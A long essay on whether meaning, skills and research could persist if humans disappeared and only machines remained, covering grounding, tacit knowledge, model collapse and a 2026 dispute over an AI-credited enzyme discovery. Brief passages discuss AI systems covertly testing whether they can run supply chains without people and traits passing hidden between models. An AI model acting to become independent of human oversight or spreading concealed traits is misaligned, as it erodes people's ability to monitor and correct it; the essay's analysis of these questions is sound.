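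The prediction about the bear held for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When Bender and Koller put the question to it, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give sensible advice. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the castaways never notice the switch, and ask whether the octopus's messages would still mean anything. This change is fair to the original argument, whose main claim is about what a system could learn from text alone. Good answers don't refute that claim by themselves, but they make it harder to say what the system is missing.

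The octopus in the story fails because it has never seen a coconut, not because it isn't human, so the story is an odd way to argue that humans are necessary. If the octopus could come ashore and watch A use the words, it might learn them. Bender and Koller similarly say that a machine given something besides text, such as photographs paired with the text or records of successful conversations, could conceivably learn some meaning. Even a collection of Java programs might be enough if it included tests that paired inputs with outputs and the machine could recognise them as tests.

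The machines with the furnace get much more than text, but on this definition they still need communicative intents. When one machine changes the entry so that others will stop using lead at 350 °C, it has something that at least resembles such an intent. Denying that the intent is real would require an argument about machine minds, which the octopus example doesn't provide.

### Causes and history

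Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can meet the challenge even without cameras or furnaces. They first separate five things that researchers call "grounding":

- referential: a representation connects to the thing in the world that it is about;
- sensorimotor: a word connects to images, sounds or movements inside the system;
- relational: a word connects to other words;
- communicative: speakers adjust to each other until they use a word in the same way;
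- epistemic: a word connects to a store of facts.

They think only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because each of the other kinds connects representations to further representations. They draw two conditions for it from mainstream theories of mental content. A state inside the system must carry information about something through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have a history of learning or selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. The second condition is meant to explain error. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, but some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution selected them for it, and they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

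A language model is causally connected to the world through people, who deal with the world and write the text the model learns from. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of us have never been near enriched uranium and can still talk about it, because we got the word from others. The model's function comes from training in which human raters reward answers that are true as well as helpful. A model that later outputs a false statement has failed at what its training selected it to do, so it has misrepresented the world and not just produced an unlikely string of words.

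Today's models therefore depend heavily on people as *sources* of meaning, but the argument at the start of this section needed people as *interpreters*. In the machine society, even the dependence on people as sources gets weaker. The new figure for lead came from measuring a sample of lead with a thermometer. A melted seal exposed the error in the old figure, so no human rater had to mark it wrong. If the machines keep the procedures that prevent such failures, their entries have both the causal connection and the history.

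Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, objects to this use of the theory in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, a direct reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière. He argues that the theory earned its credibility from cases like a frog that snaps at flies, which goes hungry if its detector fires at shadows. Training selects language models for saying the right thing, and the models only borrow their connection to the world from the raters. This seems a reasonable worry about a model that has only had to please raters, but it has less force against machines whose seals melt when they get the answer wrong.

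The two conditions may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which followed the paper's final publication in 2026, Wojciech Kryszak points out that the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller also exist because they guide successful behaviour. A furnace's temperature controller would therefore seem to qualify. It may represent temperature in some minimal way, but it plainly doesn't understand metallurgy, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without understanding anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we then gain from showing that a model's words refer, if this isn't evidence of understanding.

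The table can be about lead even if no machine understands it, so its meaning doesn't have to disappear with its human readers. But for intelligence to continue, something must also understand the table. That takes abilities such as seeing that the corrected figure rules out lead seals elsewhere in the plant, explaining why the old figure went uncorrected for so long, and noticing when a sample is too impure to trust. If a machine did all this and someone still denied that it understood, the dispute would be about what Searle thought was missing, and he didn't think only humans had it.

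### Aluminium on Twin Earth

The uranium example relies on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, argued for it in 1975 with a story about a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water but has a chemical formula other than H₂O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthling and her double could have had exactly the same thoughts and images when they said "water". Putnam held that they still referred to different liquids, because each was talking about the liquid on her own planet.

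Putnam also gave an example with metals. Suppose most people can't tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones. They can still use "aluminium" to refer to aluminium, because some experts in their community can tell the difference and the others defer to them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

The machine society could divide the labour in the same way. Aluminium melts at about 660 °C and molybdenum at about 2,620 °C, so a machine with a good furnace could tell them apart and serve as the expert for the others. For a rare metal of which no sample survives, the machines would have to defer to dead human chemists, much as we rely on dead Greeks when we talk about Socrates. That dependence on people is historical and doesn't require any of them to be alive.

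Externalism can also count against machines. If lightning happened to scorch "lead 327.5" onto a rock, the marks wouldn't be about lead, because they would have no suitable connection to it. The same would be true if a computer produced the marks at random. The theory requires contact with lead, or with someone who has had contact with it, and it's hard to see how belonging to a particular species could make a difference to that.

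### Rules and communities

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains a puzzle that threatens the machines more directly. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5 otherwise.

If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have done fits both functions. Even if you would have answered 125 when asked, that doesn't show that 125 is correct, because you would also have made mistakes on some sums, and the puzzle is what makes one answer correct and another a mistake. Similarly, every past entry in the machines' table fits the hypothesis that "lead" means lead before the year 3000 and tin afterwards.

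Kripke accepted that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. If a calculator was meant to add, for example, it has malfunctioned when it gives an answer other than the sum. That would make people necessary in a new way, as the ones who decide what counts as an error. But the same problem arises for the designer, because the sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the designer meant addition.

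Kripke's solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, appeals to the community. We say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. A person considered in isolation can't be right or wrong in the relevant sense. Many philosophers reject this, both as a reading of Wittgenstein and as an account of meaning. If it is right, meaning requires a community, but not necessarily a human one, since a group of Martians who corrected one another's sums would also qualify.

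A group of machines might be able to sustain meaning without human interpreters. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) mentions work by Angelo Cangelosi on robots that might come to share symbols by interacting socially. Agreement alone shouldn't count, however. Wittgenstein mocked the idea of buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that what it says is true, and agreement among a thousand copies of one program would be about as weak a check. The machines would need to be able to disagree, for instance because they had different instruments or training, and to have ways of finding out which of them was wrong. The laboratories that re-measured lead are a first step towards this kind of checking.

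The children in the evidence Bender and Koller cite also learn with other people. In one experiment, babies learning English picked up the distinctions between Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence that human babies need somebody to interact with, but not that every learner does or that the partner must be human.

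### Only living things?

Enactivists hold that meaning begins with life. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson uses the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar molecules aren't food in themselves. They become food in relation to an organism that has to keep rebuilding itself or die. The organism has something at stake, unlike a computer printing a melting point, and therefore has a point of view, in a very thin sense, from which some things are good and others bad. Thompson calls this *sense-making* and thinks that human understanding grows out of it.

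Cojocariu's own account is similar. He thinks organisms achieve grounding through encounters that matter to them, and that language only coordinates with the result. A cat stalking a mouse has this connection to the world without any words. A child who has played with cats has it before she learns the word "cat", and no amount of text could supply it.

On this view, the table might well have no meaning for the machines. The clearest solution would be to make machines more like organisms. In a 2009 paper on "enactive" AI, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued that, roughly, an artificial agent would have to produce and maintain itself as a distinct system and regulate its interactions with its surroundings so as to stay within the limits of its own survival. Cameras and limbs would not be enough. They thought this would be extremely hard to engineer, but an artefact could in principle do it. If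 our machine society makes its own parts from the metals in the table, and would break down if it got too many melting points wrong, then it has something at stake, though not necessarily in the way an enactivist has in mind. A stricter enactivist could insist on living cells.

Even if only living things can make sense of anything, the requirement is life, which a bacterium has. But bacteria can't read, so if every human being died tomorrow, the table would have no suitable reader until some other animal evolved the ability, which might never happen. That is a serious practical consequence, but another species could still, in principle, evolve to read it.

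### Defining the machines out

The third premise would be true by definition if we used "interpreter", "knowledge" or "intelligence" only for what human beings do. As with the Martian who reads Euclid, this changes only the words. The corrected table would still keep the seals from melting, and the old one wouldn't. The definition is no reason to count the machines' grasp of that difference for less than ours.

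Some subjects do depend on people. Gold would have a melting point without them, but it can't be legal tender or a wedding ring without a society that has money or marriage. After human beings were gone, machines could know that people once exchanged gold rings, as historians know about Roman coins, but the practice would have ended. The machines might also stop using our categories. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of AI systems could be partly or wholly "alien", because training rewards the systems for tracking whatever helps with prediction or control. A table made by such machines might have no column for lead. It could group materials by a property that no human chemist had named, and a human reader couldn't tell what it was about.

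## Can machines pass knowledge on without people?

The machines with the furnace received a table of numbers, which is easy to pass on, but much of what people know has never been in a table. An apprentice welder learns from an older one what a good weld sounds like, and by the time she can hear the difference, she may be unable to describe it. Some of this knowledge is lost every time people pass it on, so a society needs a way to replace what is lost. Machines can avoid some of those losses, but first they have to get the knowledge from the people who have it.

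### How people keep a skill alive

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while people 200 km away on the mainland had almost all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and fishing spears. Part of the difference seems to be that Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

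Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained such losses with a model of imperfect copying:

1. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group.
2. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to copy.
3. Learners make different mistakes and discoveries. The spread of their results is β, and a few of them end up better than the person they copied.
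4. The next generation copies the best of these learners, and so on.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the high side. In such a distribution, the best of N people is on average β ln N better than the mean. Copying that person therefore raises the next generation's mean by β ln N. The typical shortfall lowers it by α, and the long tail of lucky learners adds back βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. So the change in mean skill is

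Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

and skill grows only if the number of learners exceeds

N* = exp(α/β − ε).

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. Keeping the skill going takes about 83 learners at a ratio of 5 and about 616 at a ratio of 7.

Henrich starts from an estimate that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at the time of European contact. He excludes children, adults of whichever sex didn't practise the skill, and older people unlikely to learn anything new, which leaves about 800 learners. By his formula, 800 learners can sustain any skill with a ratio up to about 7.3, compared with about 8.9 for 4,000 learners. Isolation would therefore destroy only the hardest skills. That fits the stone tools, which were easier to make and became slightly finer during the same period.

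Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. They argue that children in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the number of learners has no effect on skill if everyone copies a parent or does what most people do. They also think a community has other options when its skill declines. If people catch 90 fish with a net instead of the 100 they used to catch, they can practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch.

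As for Tasmania, they say that the bone point is the only artefact we know people there stopped making. Making one involved breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, which is easier than weaving a basket or building a seaworthy bark canoe, and Tasmanians went on doing both. (Henrich calls the same islanders' boats crude canoe-rafts.)

Later that year, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues pointed out in a reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the original paper had allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person with probability p and otherwise copy a parent, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. This slows change but doesn't move the threshold unless p is zero. This result assumes that children match their parents on average. It seems likely that p is above zero, since Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from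 great hunters and prestigious shamans.

The evidence that larger populations have more complex tools is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two found the predicted link. Henrich and colleagues object that those studies used census figures instead of the number of people who learn from one another. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill. But in *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) describe their own experiment, in which larger groups did no better, and suggest that group size may help only when other conditions hold. The model explains what imperfect copying requires more convincingly than it explains what happened in Tasmania.

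### Copying without loss

Computers copy files perfectly. In Henrich's model, perfect copying means that the average loss in copying (α) and the variation among learners (β) are both zero, so average skill stays the same no matter how few learners there are. A single machine could preserve a skill that would otherwise need a population of 616 people, and could copy it to a thousand robots of the same design overnight.

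With β at zero, though, skill can't improve either, because all progress in the model comes from learners who depart from what they copied, and identical copies don't. A hundred programs that make different mistakes might therefore discover more than a million copies of one program would. Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argues that people succeed because of accumulated culture more than raw intelligence, and that nothing prevents AI systems from having a culture too. He adds that groups reason better when their members are diverse, which would give the machines a reason to keep people around. That reason would hold only as long as people added useful variety that differently built machines couldn't.

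A file also needs suitable hardware. A program that has learned to weld with one robot arm may do badly with an arm of a different length, and if so, the new robot has to learn for itself. Copying files also can't pass on skills that only people have.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of knowledge *tacit* and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and how sharply she turns depends on her angle of lean and the square of her speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

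Scientists rely on tacit knowledge too, as the sociologist Harry Collins found when he studied a new kind of laser. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. The hard part was sending an even electrical discharge through the gas without producing an arc. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed laboratories that were trying to build their own. The laser suited his study because it cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had made one of the simpler versions could make another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a laboratory's laser worked.

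Harry Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order* reports that no scientist in his study managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had talked to people who knew how, and talking to a middleman who had never built one wasn't enough. An AI system that has only read the papers is in much the same position as the middleman. Collins (2001) reports that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. He attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

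It matters a great deal why nobody had written the knowledge down. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason. Perhaps it is a secret, or perhaps it never occurs to the expert that a learner needs it.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to say how, like balancing on a bicycle. Science could describe it in principle.
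- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like knowing how to cycle politely in traffic. Collins thinks nobody can spell it out "as far as we can foresee".

Harry Collins now thinks that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that it could have been recorded but wasn't. They had to visit each other to get it, and a fuller paper or a video might have saved some of the journeys. Somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, is harder to record, but a robot doesn't need a description of how a person balances if it can learn to balance in its own way.

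Only the collective kind of knowledge might require human company. Collins says a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf can fall short before people reject it. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, and only someone familiar with the sport knows why that isn't a good move. Collins concludes that only humans have knowledge, because animals and machines don't share our social life. He admits that something is "not quite squared-away" between this conclusion and his view of knowledge as a kind of stuff that moves around.

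Language models are a good test of whether machines can pick up collective knowledge without living as members of society. The rules of ordinary conversation are a standard example of such knowledge, and nobody has ever written them all down. Language models still follow most of them after training on what people wrote to each other. So machines may be able to pick up a lot of collective knowledge this way, even if nobody can spell it out.

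Machines would have to keep learning, because manners change and a model that stopped training in 2026 would seem old-fashioned by 2040. But if people died out, there would be no new manners to learn and nobody to judge whether a loaf of bread is good. Machines would need shared standards of their own, such as how worn a bearing can get before it is worth replacing, and they could learn those from one another.

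### The vanished workforce

Popper imagined a catastrophe that destroyed everyone's learning but left the libraries. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee proposes a narrower one, in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly says in a post that chip-making knowledge is stored in engineers' minds, spreads through apprenticeship, and has been hard for other organisations to copy.

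The humans left in this story have hands, a shared culture and plenty of universities, but they still can't make chips. This shows how much depends on experienced engineers, but it gives no reason to think their successors must be human.

Cotra, who expects self-sufficient AI much sooner than Lee does, replies that AI companies would already have trained their systems on the engineers' work, because automating it would be profitable. This is plausible for the main steps of making a chip, but less so for the thousands of obscure parts that chip factories buy from elsewhere, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, objects. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will learn many physical tasks together, much as language models learned to write essays and code at around the same time.

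Rare faults would still be a problem. Suppose a fault occurs, on average, once in every thousand years of running a machine. A company with 500 of these machines will see it about once every two years, and somebody there will probably remember what to do. But a year of records from all 500 machines has only about a 40 per cent chance of including it.

Cotra also replies that sufficiently capable AI systems could fill such gaps by combing through the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Levy describes a British expedition that tried this. In 1846, its two well-equipped ships got stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic, and every member died, although the Netsilik Inuit considered the place rich in resources. Roald Amundsen later survived two winters there because the Netsilik taught him how.

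In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia tried to live on the seeds of the nardoo plant. They ground the seeds as they had seen Aboriginal people do, but missed the earlier step of roasting them. The food satisfied their hunger and probably hastened their deaths. They would have done better to copy the whole procedure, even without understanding it. Children seem inclined to copy in this way. In one experiment that Levy cites, an adult dragged sweets closer with a rake held tines down, so that many slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over, but children tended to copy the adult.

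These explorers were starving and couldn't start again. Machines with a reliable power supply and a warehouse of spare parts could survive many failures, so Cotra may well be right that they would eventually succeed. But they would have to do so before the spares ran out. A chip typically spends two or three months in the factory, so 40 consecutive attempts at three months each would take ten years. AI Impacts points out that an AI system couldn't be confident that it could run the whole supply chain unless it had tested this, and that people would probably notice the test.

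### When models learn from models

Machines can copy their knowledge perfectly from one disk to another, but developers generally make a new kind of model by training it on data rather than copying the old one. Some of the text available for training now comes from earlier models. If each generation of models learned only from what the previous one wrote, it would lose rare knowledge by chance.

Suppose one document in 10,000 describes an unusual disease, and each new model trains on 10,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, the disease has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the first batch and about an 84 per cent chance of disappearing within ten generations. Once it disappears, no later model can recover it from the data.

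In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed this kind of decline in practice and called it *model collapse*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train a successor, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original articles in each round's training data.

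Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers have no reason to throw old data away. They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. They proved that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error then never exceeds about 1.6 times its first-generation value, whereas it grows in proportion to the number of generations if each batch replaces the last. Their experiments with language models and image generators followed the same pattern.

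By 2025, researchers were arguing partly about what "collapse" meant. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. Both groups could be right, because a model can stop improving without losing what it has already learned.

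*Beyond Model Collapse*, by Feng and colleagues, probably has the most useful result for a world without people. It shows that filtering out bad output before the next round of training can prevent the decline, even when the filter is imperfect. Henrich's learners do something similar when they copy the best person and ignore everyone else. Machines could filter some of their output by checking it against the world, as the machines in the earlier example did when they melted fresh samples of lead. They could keep taking such measurements after people were gone, even with no new human writing to learn from.

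### Traditions among machines

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT summarise stories, then summarise the summaries. The details that survived best were often negative, threatening or in line with stereotypes, and people show the same biases when they pass stories on. In a similar study, Perez and colleagues (2025) found that texts drifted further towards a model's usual output when the instructions were open-ended than when they were tight. Repeated summarising would therefore be a poor way to preserve detailed knowledge, such as a repair manual.

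In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of agents on simple simulated tasks, such as finding goals in the right order. Each generation could watch the one before it but also had to explore for itself. Later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. These tasks are far easier than making chips, but the agents improved on what they inherited without a human teacher.

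Machines sometimes pass on more than anyone intends. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent, although the numbers contained no reference to owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. This kind of tacit transmission could spread a fault among related machines without the fault showing up in anything they write.

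### If people stop learning first

People can stop learning before machines replace them completely. An employer who uses AI for routine work may stop hiring trainees, who used to become experts by doing that work. If the existing experts retire before machines can handle the difficult cases, nobody will be able to handle them. Some researchers call the general problem *knowledge collapse*.

Peterson, in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models people who can either search the full range of knowledge themselves or pay less for an AI system that covers only the common middle of it. When the AI option is 20 per cent cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as they do with no discount, though the exact number depends on the model's assumptions. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who add a little to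 general knowledge when they work out problems for themselves. If AI gives them good enough advice, they stop making the effort, and general knowledge can eventually vanish while personal advice remains good.

There is some evidence that skilled workers also get worse at working without AI after they start using it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and a drop over a few months doesn't show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

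If Henrich's model is roughly right, a skill can start to decline long before its last expert retires. For a skill with a ratio of 7, the threshold is 616 learners, so the skill slowly improves if 1,000 people are learning it. If AI takes over the routine half of the work and employers train only 500 people, the skill starts to decline, even though hundreds of competent people still practise it.

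This would also undermine Cotra's first reply, because machines can't train on expert work that nobody does well any more. Companies could record their best technicians while they still have them, but the recordings might miss a fault that turns up once in ten years. To be safe, the companies would have to keep training more people than the remaining work requires until the machines had dealt with the rare faults themselves.

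## Can research go on without human researchers?

People could go on training welders and doctors for ever without finding out anything new about metals or disease. Extending knowledge takes research, which Popper described as a cycle of four steps:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

A researcher starts with a problem (P₁), proposes a tentative theory (TT) and tries to eliminate its errors (EE) by argument and experiment. What she learns raises a new problem (P₂), and the cycle begins again.

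In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. He wrote to the Berlin Observatory, where Johann Galle found Neptune within hours of getting the letter. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain why Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction. Astronomers searched for decades without finding one, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

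Le Verrier calculated where Neptune should be, and Galle found it with a telescope. Since different people can do different steps of research, a machine might be able to take over some steps and not others. We therefore have to ask about each step separately.

### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that machines can't fully replace human mathematicians comes from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961. The physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take a formal system F, meaning a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. If F is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and includes basic arithmetic, then there is a true sentence, G, that F can't prove. Roughly, G means "F does not prove G". The argument then runs:

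1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly the theorems of F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove G.
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So she can do something the machine can't, and the same goes for every other machine.

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*:

Con(F) → G

The machine can also prove that G is true if F is consistent, because F is strong enough to reproduce the reasoning. To prove G on its own, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument. The mathematician can be fairly confident that a simple system such as ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But to show that she isn't a machine herself, she would have to consider a system that includes everything she could ever prove, and nobody could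 check a system like that. Experts have been wrong about much smaller ones. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it while the second volume was at the printer's.

Lucas answered that when people notice that they have contradicted themselves, they take something back, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to prove every sentence. That is true of a machine that never takes anything back, but a programmer could write a program that tries out axioms and drops those that lead to contradictions. The statements it eventually settles on needn't be the theorems of any formal system, and if they aren't, Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. In Popper's terms, Lucas's machine has a tentative theory but no way of eliminating errors.

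Penrose thinks the brain escapes Gödel's limit by using physical processes that no computer can simulate, possibly in the protein tubes inside neurons. Few physicists or neuroscientists agree. If he is right, ordinary computers can't do all the mathematics that people can, though a different kind of machine that used the same physics might. Even then, research could continue without people. A computer that can never prove G could still prove infinitely many other theorems, and mathematicians rarely work on sentences like G.

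### Universal explainers

David Deutsch limits research, as he understands it, to *universal explainers*, beings that can find an explanation for anything that has one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that science advances through good explanations, which are hard to vary without spoiling them. The Greeks explained winter by saying that Persephone had to return to the underworld for part of every year, but almost any other quarrel among the gods would have worked as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to vary, because changing its details gives the wrong seasons. Evolution also creates knowledge, in the form of genes, but it does so without explaining anything.

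Human beings are the only universal explainers we know of, but Deutsch includes any aliens or AI systems with the same ability, and he calls all of them people. He also thinks such AI systems are possible. In 1985 he argued that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as you like. A brain is a finite physical system, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does. Penrose would reject this, since he thinks brains do something that no computer can. Deutsch's argument gives no method for writing the program, and he has been scathing about the idea that AI researchers were getting close.

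Deutsch also argues that we can't tell whether a machine has created knowledge just by looking at what it does, because its designers may have supplied the knowledge. He discusses robots that learn to walk by simulated evolution. Their walking improves, but perhaps only because a graduate student chose the body, the programming language and the scoring in a way that made walking easy to find. To find out, we would need to know what the student contributed. Biologists had this kind of argument in September 2026.

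### Who found the enzyme system?

The argument began with *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic said that Claude had found a previously unknown system involving one of them in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

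People chose the original problem. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. About 950 copies of Claude then worked for roughly 21 hours. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500, and cut those to about 20. Nobody had told them what would make an example interesting. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, argues that this matters because an ordinary search program finds only features that somebody listed in advance.

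A machine proposed the tentative theory. One of the agents noticed a stretch of about 200 letters that repeated over and over while it was reading the DNA beside an enzyme's gene. It concluded that it had found a new biological system. The repeats look somewhat like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists had already described the enzyme in 2021, as Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out, but hadn't described the repeats or linked them to a neighbouring gene.

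The agent and the company's scientists both took part in eliminating errors. Before it filed its report, the agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature. The scientists then looked at data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. They put the repeats into *E. coli* and got small RNA molecules again. They haven't shown that the enzyme works, or that it uses any of this RNA.

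What the system does is still an open problem. Some biologists thought Anthropic had announced a discovery before making one. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the gist of a widely shared complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. This is close to Deutsch's distinction between having knowledge and having an explanation. By his standard, no human or machine has yet explained the repeats.

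A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had already found the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Rodríguez Mestre says the group identified the sequences in 2022, four years before Anthropic did, and named them "jumbotrons", but hadn't published the results. He says Claude had access to his thesis, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

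He suggests two explanations. Anthropic may have trained Claude on his group's work, in which case the tentative theory came from Copenhagen. He says he can't prove this, and the company denies it. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew roughly what to look for and steered the search. In that case, people did much more to define the problem than the phrase "interesting new examples" suggests.

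Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave seven of its models the same DNA sequences and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted its repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When the models got the DNA in files, along with tools for analysing it, one of them spotted the repeats only 32 per cent of the time. In 39 per cent of those attempts, it never read a long enough stretch of DNA to see more than one repeat.

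So models can notice these repeats by reading the DNA, and they often miss them when they don't read it. This is weak evidence against the idea that Claude was remembering somebody's thesis. But it doesn't show whether there was steering, because the company had already picked out the right sequences for this test, while the original search had to find them among 1.9 billion groups of proteins. In principle, an outside group could test both explanations by giving the same prompt to a model that finished training before 2022, but no model that old could do the work.

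Infobae also reports that, in the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers described similar repeats next to a different family of enzymes. They had used a model trained only on DNA, so its training data could not have included anyone's thesis. That makes it more plausible that Claude made its discovery independently, though the two discoveries were not the same.

The dispute is partly about credit, which wouldn't matter in a world without people, but the source of the idea still would. If Claude could find the repeats only because Rodríguez Mestre's group had found them first, machines like it would run out of discoveries soon after people stopped making them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians similarly suspected that the company's system had drawn on the ideas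 of two mathematicians working on the problem.

### What the AI companies report about themselves

The most detailed figures on automated research come from companies that use AI to develop AI. These companies chose what to measure and measured it themselves, so the figures below deserve some caution.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Nor does it show that agents were doing three-quarters of the research, since an agent can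 spend a day on something that nobody uses.

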